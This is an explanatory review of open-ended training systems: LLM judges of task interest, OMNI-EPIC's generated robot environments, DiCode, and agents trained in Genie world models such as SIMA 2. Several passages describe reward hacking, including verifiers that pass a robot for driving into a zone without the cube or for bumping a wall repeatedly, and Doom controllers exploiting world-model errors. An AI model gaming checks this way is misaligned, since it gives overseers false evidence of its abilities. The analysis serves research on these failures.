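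Agreement was weaker still on problems that models had written. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 competition problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and asked 30 new participants to rate the rest. The participants found them fairly interesting, with average ratings of 59 to 63 across the three models' problems. But the model whose ratings best matched theirs reached a correlation of only 0.34, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Models that agreed with people about human-written problems were no better than others at judging these. This weaker result is more relevant to open-ended generation, where a model judges tasks that a model has written.

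The study is small, and enjoying a contest problem is different from finding a good training task for a robot or a software agent. It supports only a limited version of the inheritance argument, in which models have learned roughly what people on average find interesting in material much like what people have already written.

### Bias in judges of novelty

Researchers have studied model judgments of novelty most closely for scientific ideas. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models received a research idea with summaries of related work and a scoring guide. They mostly gave middling-to-high scores of 3 or 4 and avoided calling any idea "not novel", claiming some new aspect even where there was none. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports a similar tendency to rate ideas as moderately novel, although the models' written reasons often matched human ones. Its method estimates novelty from the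 model's internal activations during reasoning and gives the model this estimate before it answers. This improved performance by 22.3% over strong baselines, which suggests that models have some information about novelty that their stated scores don't reflect.

The direction of such a bias matters for OMNI's filter. If the judge labels a dull task interesting, the agent wastes some practice, but if it labels a useful task boring, the thousandfold cut in weight nearly removes that task from training. A judge that rarely labels tasks boring will make more of the less harmful mistakes, but it will also do less of the filtering the system needs.

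Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a bias that would be a more serious problem. They used a language model to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 computer science papers. They then gave other models the earlier work that each paper built on and had them write five research questions of their own. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions, and two human experts compared 50 pairs without knowing the source of either question.

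The experts and the models disagreed about which questions were less obvious. One expert favoured the published paper's question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%, whereas Gemini scored GPT-5.5's question higher in 82% of cases and DeepSeek in 52%. Part of this gap comes from the design, since GPT-5.5 received each judge's highest score across five questions, while the published paper had only one question. That advantage doesn't explain why the experts preferred the published questions. They described many of the generated questions as narrow and too closely tied to the background papers.

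The judges' errors may come partly from their prompts. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini score how closely each question stuck to a single source, it rated the published papers' questions as clearly broader than those of any model. So Gemini could detect narrowness but gave it too little weight when scoring novelty. Asking about specific faults may therefore work better than asking, as OMNI does, for tasks that are novel, diverse and worth learning.

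It is unclear how far these findings apply to training tasks. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) points out that large evaluations of novelty judges have used ideas written by people, while studies of generated ideas have been small and specific. It also notes that a model's verdict can depend on the order of the items and on whether it scores them singly or in pairs.

### Similar answers from different models

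A judge can only choose among the tasks that a generator proposes. If the generator keeps proposing tasks based on a few familiar ideas, even a perfect judge can't supply the missing ones, and a judge with the same bias may not penalise the repetition.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits by collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured the similarity of answers with sentence embeddings, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Using one company's model to propose tasks and another's to judge them may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

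*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that these figures overstate the problem. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the excess similarity remained. Nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers for comparison, so the evidence doesn't show that models' answers are less varied than people's.

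Both studies nonetheless found that models gave the same few answers very often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. Asking for startling or unusual imagery made the answers more varied by the embedding measures. Across 12 topics, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and this increase was not statistically significant.

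This suggests that asking a task generator for novelty may change the wording of its tasks more than their substance. Including an archive of past tasks in the prompt could help by giving the generator specific tasks to avoid, but neither study tested this.

### Optimising against the judge

Even a judge that usually agrees with people can fail once a system searches for tasks the judge rates highly. For a mild example, suppose a judge's score is a task's true worth plus an independent error, and that worth and error each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring task out of 10 will have, on average, a score of 2.2 and a true worth of 1.1. Out of 1,000 tasks, the average winner will have a score of 4.6 and a true worth of 2.3. A longer search still finds better tasks, but the judge overrates the winner by a growing margin.

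The outcome is worse if the judge greatly overrates a few tasks, because a longer search is more likely to find them. It is worse still if the generator learns from the scores, since it can then learn to produce such tasks. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection. They expect any model of interestingness to show faults once it becomes a target, such as when a task generator is fine-tuned to score highly on it.

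OMNI's experiments did little to test whether the model judging interestingness could be misled. In Crafter and BabyAI, the list of tasks was fixed, so no process searched for tasks that would fool the judge. In the kitchen environment, GPT-4 proposed tasks in a single step and wasn't trained on an interestingness score. The good results therefore don't show whether the judge would stay reliable over thousands of rounds of selection.

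OMNI already limits the effect of some of the judge's mistakes. It multiplies the judge's verdict by a weight based on learning progress, so a task wrongly judged interesting still gets less practice if the agent learns nothing from it. This does not protect against tasks that are learnable but pointless, which the judge is there to remove. OMNI-EPIC adds a second judgment after building an environment, but that judge is also a foundation model and may make similar mistakes.

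Zhang and colleagues also expect OMNI to improve as foundation models do. Better models will plausibly make fewer reasoning errors, such as failing to see that a compound task contains nothing new, but it is less certain that their taste will improve. In Mishra and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and o3 were among the models whose spread of ratings differed most from that of humans, while the much smaller Mistral 7B was closest.

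The most direct answer to Goodhart's law is to keep correcting the judge. Zhang and colleagues propose fine-tuning it on human ratings of its verdicts as often as necessary, much as developers use human preferences to train chatbots, but they did not test this. It would bring human labour back into a process meant to run without it, and the raters would often disagree. Sinhahajari and colleagues' two experts gave the same verdict on only 60% of pairs. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments for each item and found that model judges matched human ratings less well on answers of similar quality that divided the raters. Training on average ratings would not teach a judge which side of such a disagreement favours the better training task.

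## How does OMNI-EPIC write and keep its own environments?

In most of its tests, OMNI picked tasks from a fixed list, in a world built by people. In OMNI-EPIC, a foundation model writes the world as well. It turns each task into a Python program that runs in PyBullet, an existing physics simulator, so the system can build only what PyBullet can simulate. For that reason, Faldor and colleagues do not claim it is Darwin Complete yet.

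In most of the OMNI-EPIC experiments, the learner is a simulated R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*. It can move forward or backward, turn either way, jump, or do nothing. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of its joints and a 64×64-pixel colour image.

### From a description to a working bridge

The archive starts with three written tasks: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal. In the run the paper describes in most detail, the robot soon learned task 1, crossing a bridge whose segments move up and down. Task 4 then combined the moving segments with the gaps.

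The archive stores each task as a description and a program. To propose a new task, the system picks a stored task at random and uses embeddings to find the ones most similar to it. The prompt then includes up to five tasks that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. Faldor and colleagues chose similar tasks over varied ones so that each new task could build on earlier ones.

Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, takes these examples as input and generates a text description of a new task. The prompt specifies a task that the robot could learn, given its record, and that is also novel, useful, creative or surprising. It also includes the constraint that the robot can push objects but can't grab, carry or stack them.

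The same model then turns the description into code, with five example programs as a guide. For task 4, the program has these parts:

| Part | What it does in task 4 |
|---|---|
| World | Creates two platforms 25 m apart and six 3 m segments with 1 m gaps between them |
| Reset | Puts the robot on the start platform |
| Step | Moves each segment up and down by 1 m every two seconds, out of step with its neighbours |
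| Reward | Gives 1 point per step while the robot's body is above the platform's surface and −1 otherwise, plus its speed towards the end platform |
| Termination | Ends the attempt if the robot's body drops below the centre of the start platform |
| Success check | Passes the robot if it is within 0.25 m of the end platform's centre, measured horizontally |

If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to five times. If the code still crashes, the system discards the task and requests another. These repairs address only crashes, so a program that runs may still not match its description. For example, the description of task 1 calls for five 3 m segments, which would leave 2 m of the 17 m between the platforms uncovered, so the program makes each segment 3.4 m long.

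Task 4 has a less helpful mismatch. According to the description, the robot succeeds when it reaches the end platform, which is 3 m square. But the program checks whether the robot is within half the platform's thickness of the centre, apparently having confused thickness with width. A robot that crosses the bridge and stops a metre from the centre therefore fails. In practice, the reward for approaching the centre should bring the robot close enough to pass.

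Once the code runs, GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. The system needs this second judgment because the model that proposes tasks sees only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues also expect a model to be better at evaluating an idea than at producing one. The standard is low, because the prompt lists five qualities (novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, and useful to people) and a task needs only one.

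The robot then trains for two million steps with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a world model and trains the policy on that model's predictions. This takes about an hour on two GPUs. Except on the starting tasks, the robot starts with a copy of the policy from the most similar task it has learned. For task 4, that was the policy from task 1.

With that head start, the robot learned task 4, and the system stored the task as learned. When a robot fails, a model revises the environment, for example by changing the reward or removing an obstacle, and the robot tries again. The paper's settings allow one revision. If the robot still fails, the system archives the task as a failure, and it can then serve as an example of what is currently too hard.

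### Keeping tasks within reach

OMNI calculated learning progress from success rates. In OMNI-EPIC, the model that proposes tasks instead has to infer from the lists of successes and failures what is learnable.

OMNI-EPIC did this reasonably well in the run with task 4, one of five short runs in which robots actually trained. The robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected one as uninteresting. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving bridge, later platform-crossing tasks didn't involve pushing anything. After the robot failed an obstacle course, the next course had the same goal but fewer obstacles.

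To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Faldor and colleagues repeated the run with one part changed at a time:

| Change | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Random examples from the archive instead of similar ones | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 |

Without failed examples, the model kept proposing tasks much like ones the robot had already failed. These are single runs, however, and the prompt in the last comparison also included a request for rich environments with many diverse objects and terrains, which the standard prompt lacks. That request could have caused some of the drop from 16 to 0.

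Faldor and colleagues tested the head start more carefully, with 25 generated tasks and five repetitions. Robots that started from an earlier policy learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% for robots that started from scratch. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (42.1% to 69.5% and 31.6% to 53.7%), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The share of tasks learned fell as the runs went on, while the gap between the two groups widened. Faldor and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks were getting harder. Faulty environment code would also lower the share learned, but it wouldn't obviously make a head start more valuable, so increasing difficulty fits both trends better.

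### Two hundred tasks and no training

Training takes an hour per task, so Faldor and colleagues used a longer run without training to show the variety of tasks the system generates. No robot attempted any task during the run's 200 iterations, which exclude programs that failed to run, and the system treated every task it kept as learned.

The tasks became very different from the initial three. None of those had moving objects, but many later ones included moving platforms, buttons, levers or obstacles. The tasks formed loose groups, such as kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing terrain. Tasks in the same group varied in their details. In several, the robot had to fetch an object and bring it back, but one took place outdoors, another in connected rooms, and a third on two floors joined by a ramp. Faldor and colleagues searched online for the same environments and found none, though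 they can't rule out that the model reproduced some from its training data.

Many of these ideas would have suited the robot poorly. In the outdoor task, the robot has to lift or carry a ball that is too heavy to push all the way, even though the prompt ruled out carrying. Another task has the robot set tables in a busy restaurant and stack the dishes neatly. A system that didn't check for success would store both tasks as learned and offer them as starting points for later ones.

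In a third example, the robot's described task is to clear a construction site by picking up 15 pieces of debris and placing them in the correct bins. The program simplifies this to something closer to what the robot can do. A piece counts as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when it touches the correct bin, which is a solid block. The archived task is therefore to push the debris, although its description still says to sort it.

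The 200 iterations show that the model can keep producing varied descriptions and code that runs, but not that a robot could learn the tasks or that the sequence would have looked the same if real failures had entered the archive.

### Measuring diversity and progress

Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions. One has no archive. The other, called "Learning Progress Only", leaves out the request for interesting tasks and GPT-4o's judgment. Despite its name, it does not calculate learning progress.

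To measure diversity, the researchers converted each task's description and code into an embedding and reduced it to a point on a plane. They divided the plane into a grid and counted how many cells contained at least one task. A system that explores different ideas fills more cells than one that keeps making small variations. In long runs without training, OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more cells than either reduced version. In short runs with training, the trend was similar but not always statistically significant.

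The long-run result is less certain than the paper's p < 0.05 suggests, because each method was run only three times. If two methods are equally good, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six scores between them. In only one of these does every OMNI-EPIC run beat every run of the other method, so the lowest p-value an exact one-sided test can give is 1/20, or 0.05. The reported value must come from an approximation or from more than one measurement per run.

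The version without an archive is also easy to beat. The language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, is set to zero, so it tends to give the same answer to the same prompt. Without a changing set of past tasks in its prompt, it would probably repeat itself. The comparison with the version that doesn't ask for interesting tasks is more informative.

Faldor and colleagues also measured whether agents were learning, since diversity alone doesn't show this. They began with ANNECS (Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved), a measure from *Enhanced POET*. An environment counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when it was created and the system eventually solved it. A rising total is meant to show that the process hasn't run out of useful challenges.

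ANNECS can rise even if the new environments are dull variations on old ones. Faldor and colleagues therefore introduced ANNECS-OMNI, which also requires a foundation model to judge each new environment interesting compared with those already solved. In five training runs of each method, OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both reduced versions, and its score was still rising when the runs ended.

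ANNECS-OMNI's additional requirement, that a model judge each task interesting, added little information about OMNI-EPIC itself. OMNI-EPIC's ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI totals were identical because the model found every learned task interesting. This is to be expected when one foundation model proposes tasks it considers interesting, another filters them by the same criterion, and the score depends on a third judgment of the same kind.

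OMNI-EPIC also beat both reduced versions on plain ANNECS, so its advantage doesn't depend on the final judgment of interest. But plain ANNECS counts solved environments, and in these runs a program written by a language model determined whether an environment was solved. Human ratings of the archive, or tests on tasks from outside it, would have been more independent evidence.

### What the success check lets through

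The model that writes an environment also writes its verifier, a program that checks for success. The verifier is separate from the reward that guides the robot step by step.

As Faldor and colleagues argue, the check is less prone to reward hacking because the robot doesn't train on it. An error in the check still affects later proposals, the choice of starting policies and the ANNECS total, because the check decides which tasks enter the archive as learned.

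Keeping the check separate from the reward also gives little protection if both contain the same mistake, as they do in two tasks from the paper's main short run. In task 19, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone. The program's variable for the distance between the cube and the zone actually holds the distance between the *robot* and the zone, and both the reward and the check use it. A robot that drives into the zone without pushing the cube therefore earns the reward for delivering it and passes the check.

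In task 25, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box, and jump onto the wall. Any contact with the wall passes the check. The reward gives 10 points each time the robot makes new contact, so bumping into the wall repeatedly scores higher than climbing it once. Both environments are exploitable, and an agent that found the shortcut would add false information about its abilities to the archive.

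Other errors make a task harder than intended. In task 6, the robot has to kick a ball into a moving goal, and the attempt is supposed to end if the ball leaves the field. But the program treats the field's centre line as its edge, and the ball starts on that line, so any drift to one side ends the attempt.

Faldor and colleagues tested the success check in a study with 50 online participants, who read task descriptions, watched videos of the robot's attempts, and said whether it had succeeded. Their answers agreed with the check 72.7% of the time. The paper gives no breakdown of the disagreements, so it is unclear whether the check more often passed failures or rejected successes. Some of the disagreements could also be mistakes by the participants, who spent less than a minute on each answer.

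The participants' 72.7% agreement with the check is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the attempts had passed it. In the main short run, the robot learned 16 of the 22 tasks it trained on, which is also 72.7%. Someone who watched one attempt at each of these tasks and called every one a success would have agreed with the check as often as the participants did. The match may be a coincidence, since the study could have used different videos, but a 72.7% agreement rate doesn't by itself show that the check is better than a program that always answers yes.

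Using images to check an attempt might avoid some coding errors. Faldor and colleagues tried this by giving a vision-language model one snapshot per second, along with the task description and code, but early tests found it too inaccurate. They expect accuracy to improve as such models get better.

### From many specialists to one policy

OMNI-EPIC trains a separate policy for each task. Starting from an earlier policy helped robots learn new tasks, but they still trained for two million steps on each one, so this doesn't show that they could succeed at tasks they hadn't trained on. Faldor and colleagues say they offer no evidence of such generalisation, which was not the paper's aim. They think a single policy trained on a large archive could generalise, as AdA did in its 3D world, but they lacked the computing power to test this. *G-Sim* (2025) adds that environments written as code, such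 as OMNI-EPIC's, are rarely designed to match real systems.

Two OMNI-EPIC researchers later worked on DiCode, a level-writing system that does train one policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes the system and its tests in Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat. Unlike OMNI-EPIC, DiCode has a fixed goal of making the agent better at the ordinary game. A level is worthwhile if it helps the agent do that, so DiCode doesn't use a model to judge whether levels are interesting.

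The model can rearrange the terrain, change the agent's starting equipment, and alter rules such as how much damage a weapon does. The program looks for a parent level that the agent passes at least half the time, but only if the agent passes each of that level's existing variants less than a quarter of the time. It thus returns to levels that the agent can handle but whose variants have so far been too hard. One early level teaches the agent to make iron armour and supplies a ready-made workstation and extra resources. After the agent did well, the model wrote a version without this help.

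DiCode also had to stop agents from ignoring the levels' goals. Craftax gives frequent small rewards for things like eating and collecting resources, so an agent could keep earning these without ever attempting the new skill. A suitable level would then look too hard, which would mislead the model about what to write next. The program therefore gives a bonus for reaching the level's goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average score in the ordinary game.

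OMNI-EPIC tries to repair faulty code. DiCode instead generates more levels than it needs and discards those that crash, because repairs took more computing than they were worth.

After two billion steps of training, DiCode's agents averaged 48.55 points on 1,024 new Craftax worlds. The best comparison agent, which trained on the ordinary game with no curriculum, averaged 41.59, and none of the older curriculum methods tested did better. The difference was clearest in skills that depend on many earlier steps. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of attempts, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, compared with none. The two billion steps don't include the computing that the language model used to write levels, so DiCode used more computing in total than the other methods.

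Variants of the system help to explain the improvement:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | 45.88 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Ordinary game only | 41.59 |
| Model receives no parent level or results from the agent | 41.12 |

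Writing the world contributed much more than setting goals within it. But worlds written without information about the agent did not help, which agrees with OMNI-EPIC's tests of its own prompts. Choosing parents at random lowered the average only slightly but nearly eliminated success in the later fights, where the agents needed the right intermediate levels.

This is better evidence for generated environments than anything in the OMNI-EPIC paper, because people designed the game used to test the agents, and its scoring doesn't depend on a generated check. But it covers a narrow kind of generalisation, since the test worlds had the same rules with new layouts, and a fifth of the training took place in the ordinary game.

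In the more recent *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a person chooses the task instead of the model. The person describes a game in a short prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro writes it in JavaScript. A script then runs the game and checks that repeating the same actions produces the same images. Every game in their experiments passed on the first attempt. Like OMNI-EPIC's repairs, this check confirms that the program works but not that it is the game the person wanted. PlayTrain relies on people to judge that, and anyone can open the game in a browser, play it, and ask the model for corrections.

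PlayTrain's main advantage is speed. On a machine with four GPUs, it averaged 1.07 million agent steps per second across 24 remakes of older games, while OMNI-EPIC's robots took about an hour for two million steps. The two aren't directly comparable, because OMNI-EPIC simulates 3D physics and uses a more demanding learning algorithm. But training time limited OMNI-EPIC's real runs to a couple of dozen tasks, and faster environments would allow longer tests.

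Other researchers generate environments for agents that move through simulated spaces. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent to build the environments. Like DiCode, *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) adapts its environments to a particular learner, generating them according to a navigation agent's current policy.

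## Can agents be trained inside worlds generated by video models such as Genie?

Agents can train in worlds generated by video models, which, unlike OMNI-EPIC, don't need a physics simulator or code for every object. The clearest example is SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind that improved by practising in worlds generated by the company's Genie 3 model. But its tasks there mostly involved navigation, and another model judged whether it had succeeded.

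### How Genie learned controls from unlabelled video

To learn what a button does, a model normally needs recordings that pair each video frame with the button the player pressed. Internet videos rarely include the button presses. The first Genie (2024) learned without them, from about 30,000 hours of video of people playing two-dimensional platform games. It has three parts.

The *video tokenizer* compresses frames into tokens, each one of 1,024 possible codes. The rest of the system can then predict tokens instead of raw pixels, much as a language model predicts pieces of words.

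The *latent action model* works out what the player might have done between one frame and the next. During training, its encoder sees the frames so far and the next frame, and has to summarise the change by choosing one of only eight codes. Its decoder then tries to reconstruct the next frame without seeing it:

- encoder: frames 1 to *t* + 1 → action code *a*ₜ
- decoder: frames 1 to *t*, and the codes up to *a*ₜ → a guess at frame *t* + 1

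Eight codes are far too few to describe a picture, so a code helps the decoder most when it carries information missing from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is largely the player's choice to run, jump or stand still. Nobody assigns meanings to the codes, so a player learns what each one does by trying it. A code that makes the character jump in one world will usually do the same in another.

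The *dynamics model*, which has most of Genie's 11 billion parameters, predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and action codes. When a person plays, they choose the code that the encoder would otherwise infer. The tokenizer turns the predicted tokens back into a picture, and the cycle repeats.

"Genie: Generative Interactive Environments" also tests whether latent actions can help train an agent. The latent action model labelled videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game, and a policy was trained to imitate the labels. The policy then needed as few as 200 examples with real button presses to match one trained on the true actions throughout. This shows that an agent can use the latent actions, but the agent learned from recordings of an existing game and did not practise in a world that Genie had generated.

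### From ten seconds to a few minutes

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to three-dimensional worlds. The model starts from a single image and responds to a keyboard and mouse. It compresses each frame, then predicts the next compressed frame by diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps. To make the controls more reliable, it uses classifier-free guidance, which in effect exaggerates the difference between a prediction that uses the player's action and one that ignores it. The best-looking version was too slow to play live, and a faster version had lower quality.

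Genie 3, announced in August 2025 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), was the first in the series to run in real time without that compromise. It generates a world from a text description at 24 frames per second and 720p resolution. While the world is running, a user can type in an event, such as a change of weather or a new character arriving. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest that such events could teach agents to handle the unexpected.

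Genie 3 refers to earlier frames to keep its worlds consistent, instead of storing a three-dimensional map. If a player looks away from a tree and back, the tree is still there only because the model remembers those frames, and its visual memory goes back about a minute. Small errors also accumulate because each frame depends on earlier ones that the model generated.

Google DeepMind announced a successor, Genie 4, in October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, list sound, better physics, more natural human movement and steering by the company's Gemini models among its additions. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

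| Model | Announced | How long a world holds together | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | 16 frames of memory | About 1 frame per second |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Up to a minute; 10–20 seconds in most published examples | Real time only at reduced quality |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | A few minutes, with about a minute of visual memory | 24 frames per second |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Up to two minutes | Real time |

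The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* describes two minutes as double the previous limit, so the comparison is probably with Genie 3's one-minute memory or the 60-second cap on its public version. The last two rows therefore do not show that Genie 4 is less stable. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that details still drift and objects can abruptly change or vanish.

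Parker-Holder and Fruchter name five limits of Genie 3, and each rules out some kinds of training:

- An agent can perform only a narrow range of actions. Typed events can change much more, but the agent doesn't necessarily cause them.
- The model has trouble simulating several independent agents that interact, which makes it a poor place to practise teamwork.
- It can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy.
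- Writing is often legible only if it appears in the prompt, so tasks that depend on signs or menus are unreliable.
- A session lasts minutes, not hours.

Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) warn in *Project Genie* that the public prototype's worlds may depart from the prompt or from real physics, and that its characters can be slow to respond or hard to control.

Speed also limits training. If an agent acts on every frame, two million steps in one Genie 3 world take about 23 hours. OMNI-EPIC's robots trained for that many steps in about an hour, and PlayTrain's simple games ran at more than a million steps per second. Matching that speed would take about 45,000 copies of Genie 3 running at once, though PlayTrain's games are far simpler to draw.

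These limits also matter for Clune's idea of a Darwin Complete generator, which could express any possible learning environment. He suggested in 2019 that a neural network acting as a world model might qualify. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes Genie as having achieved such a universal world model. That claim goes too far, because Genie 3 can't reliably show a page of text or a conversation among several agents. It can depict an enormous variety of places, but an environment is also defined by what an agent can do there and how long the consequences last.

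### A world without goals

Formally, an environment determines the next state, what the agent observes and the reward. Genie supplies only the first two. It predicts what the agent will see after an action, but it doesn't set tasks or calculate rewards. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested an earlier SIMA agent in Genie 3, they gave the goals to the agent, and the world model received only the agent's movements.

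A verifier in a Genie world has to infer the missing reward from the images alone, whereas in a world written as code, such as OMNI-EPIC's bridge, a program can compute it by comparing coordinates.

Even a perfect verifier can misjudge an agent from the pictures, because the world may change for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. Parker-Holder and colleagues published a Genie 2 clip in which a ghost appears in a garden although the player does nothing. An agent told to find a ghost there could have passed by standing still. Conversely, an agent told to return to a red door may fail because the model no longer generates the door. From a single attempt, it is hard to tell whether the result reflects the agent's skill or a change the agent didn't cause.

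In Genie 4, according to The Indian Express, the language model Gemini can plan what happens and check frames while the world model generates them. This might reduce continuity errors, but keeping a scene coherent is a different task from scoring an agent.

### Testing SIMA 2 in unfamiliar worlds

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, trained to play three-dimensional games. It sees the screen but gets no hidden information about the game, and it outputs keyboard and mouse commands along with written reasoning and replies to the user. Most of its training data came from people playing. It then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks, most of them devised by people, whose success a program could check. None of this training used Genie worlds.

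Specialised training improved SIMA 2's performance in the games. Ordinary Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after the researchers worked on the prompts. SIMA 2 came close to human performance overall. However, the training lowered scores on a science benchmark by 19.5% and on a mathematics benchmark by 15.4% relative to the original model. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest.

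The team tested SIMA 2 in games it had never trained on to see whether its skills carried over. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, whereas its predecessor managed two. Its knowledge of Minecraft could have come partly from Gemini's training data, since there is so much material about the game online. ASKA, a Viking survival game, is a cleaner test because it was first released in 2024, and SIMA 2 outperformed its predecessor there too.

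The team also placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic towns and landscapes from Genie 3, where it could find its way to particular places and objects, but they gave no success rates for this demonstration. In earlier trials in Genie 2, a SIMA agent followed instructions to open a red or a blue door. Both results show that an agent trained elsewhere can act in a generated world, but not that an agent can learn from one.

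### Training SIMA 2 on its own attempts

To address that question, the SIMA Team added two more Gemini models. One is a *task setter*, which looks at the current scene and gives the agent an instruction it can probably carry out. It can also receive the agent's past results and choose tasks that target weak skills, much as OMNI-EPIC's prompt includes successes and failures.

The other is a *reward model*, which scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The scoring instructions cover whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted these instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of paired videos. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

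The team first tested the reward model without the task setter. SIMA 2 practised a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop menu. At first it succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed the threshold on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours.

The comparison with people needs some care because the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the agent could have learned to score well with that particular model. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean more success, because the model deducts points for wasted movement. An agent that walks straight to the berries can outscore a person who looks around on the way.

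The second ASKA experiment is more convincing because it used the game's progression as a test. This time the task setter chose what to practise, and was told to focus on skills that help a player advance. ASKA's crafting menu differs from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it until the task setter made it practise using the menu repeatedly. The researchers then gave the trained agent instructions that led it through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Because people gave the instructions during the test, the result is evidence that the agent got better at carrying out tasks, but not that it can plan them independently.

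The experiment in Genie 3 tested whether practice in some generated worlds helps an agent in others. The researchers split a set of worlds and tasks into urban scenes, where SIMA 2 trained, and natural scenes, where they tested it. One training task was to look for a lollipop in a sweet shop, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom. The tasks were mainly about navigation.

Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more on a scale where 50 marks success. They also rose on most of the test tasks, although SIMA 2 had not practised in any natural scene. The SIMA Team describes this as the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside a universal world model.

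The result is real, and the split between town and countryside makes it harder to explain as memorisation, but several other explanations remain. The test scores depend on Gemini's judgment, as the training rewards did. Genie 3 also generated both halves of the split, so SIMA 2 may have adapted to the way Genie 3 responds to its controls, which would help only in Genie 3 worlds. Giving another copy of SIMA 2 the same amount of extra practice in ordinary games would help separate the value of generated worlds from the value of practice, as would testing the Genie-trained agent in a conventional game.

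The design also left mostly untested the open-ended part of the loop, in which a system keeps inventing new worlds worth learning from. The worlds and tasks were split in advance, so the experiment measured whether an agent could learn from them. A model of interestingness like OMNI's could in principle choose the text prompts for Genie, and an archive could store the ones that worked. The SIMA Team doesn't propose this, but it does raise the broader possibility of agents that keep learning in an endless supply of generated worlds.

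### Exploiting a learned world

An agent trained in a world model can succeed by finding places where the model's predictions are wrong in the agent's favour, which it couldn't do in a faithful simulator. Reward hacking usually exploits a flaw in the scoring, but here the agent can exploit errors in the simulated physics even when the scoring is correct.

The standard demonstration is Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), which used a level of the shooting game Doom where monsters throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

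The researchers recorded 10,000 attempts by a player that moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers. A second network took the current list and the player's action, and learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. They then trained a very small controller entirely inside these predictions and ran it in the real game.

Because the future is uncertain, the second network predicts a range of possible next states and the program draws one at random. A *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the program nearly always picks a likely outcome, and at a high one it picks unlikely outcomes more often. The setting had a large effect:

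| Temperature | Average score inside the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost unbeatable inside the model because the monsters hardly ever fired. In the real game, it did slightly worse than a player moving at random, who averaged 210. Even at higher temperatures, some controllers found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made a fireball disappear as it was forming, neither of which is possible in Doom.

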